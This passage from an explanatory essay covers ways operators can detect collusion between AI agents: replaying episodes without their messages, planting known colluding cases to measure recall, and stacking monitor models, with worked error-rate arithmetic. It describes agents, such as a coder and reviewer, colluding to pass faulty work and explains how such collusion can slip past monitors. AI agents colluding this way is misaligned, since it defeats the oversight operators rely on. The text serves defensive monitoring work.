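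Operators can also rerun a case involving AI agents, whereas an investigator can't repeat Adam's month without his calls to Bella. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* proposes replaying an episode under changed conditions to see whether the coordination continues when the agents can't communicate normally, but it does not test this. Nakamura and colleagues made a similar comparison in the laboratory by giving some agents a private channel, though they were not investigating an alarm from a deployed system.

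Suppose an operator suspects the coder and reviewer in the software team of colluding. Language models don't always give the same answer, so one replay would prove little. If the reviewer approves the faulty change 60 per cent of the time when it can read the coder's messages and 30 per cent of the time when it can't, the operator needs about 40 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This is easy for a short task, but much harder if the agents were dealing with customers or a market, which the operator can't replay. A difference would show that the messages affected the reviewer's decision, but not that they were meant for collusion, because the coder might have persuaded the reviewer honestly. If there is no difference, the two agents may be colluding without messages, or they may both have missed the same fault.

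Planting known cases is a better-established method. Researchers have planted colluding agents in the laboratory and fake accounts on Facebook. An operator who plants 100 cases among working agents and catches 90 can be fairly confident that recall for cases of that kind is between about 82 and 95 per cent. No intelligence agency can measure recall on terrorist cells this way. But planted cases don't measure the false-positive rate, and agents might collude in ways nobody thought to plant.

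Finally, a second model can read every flagged transcript, which would take people far too long. In Rose and colleagues' blackjack tests, such a model worked well when it had seen examples of the collusion it was looking for, but could fail badly with only general instructions.

In the earlier example of a million runs, a detector flagged about 10,000 harmless runs and four collusive ones. If a second model reviews the flagged runs, catching 90 per cent of the collusive ones and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 100 harmless runs remain flagged and only 3 per cent of the alarms are correct. A third model with the same error rates would raise that share to about 75 per cent. These figures again assume that the models make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they are copies of the same model.
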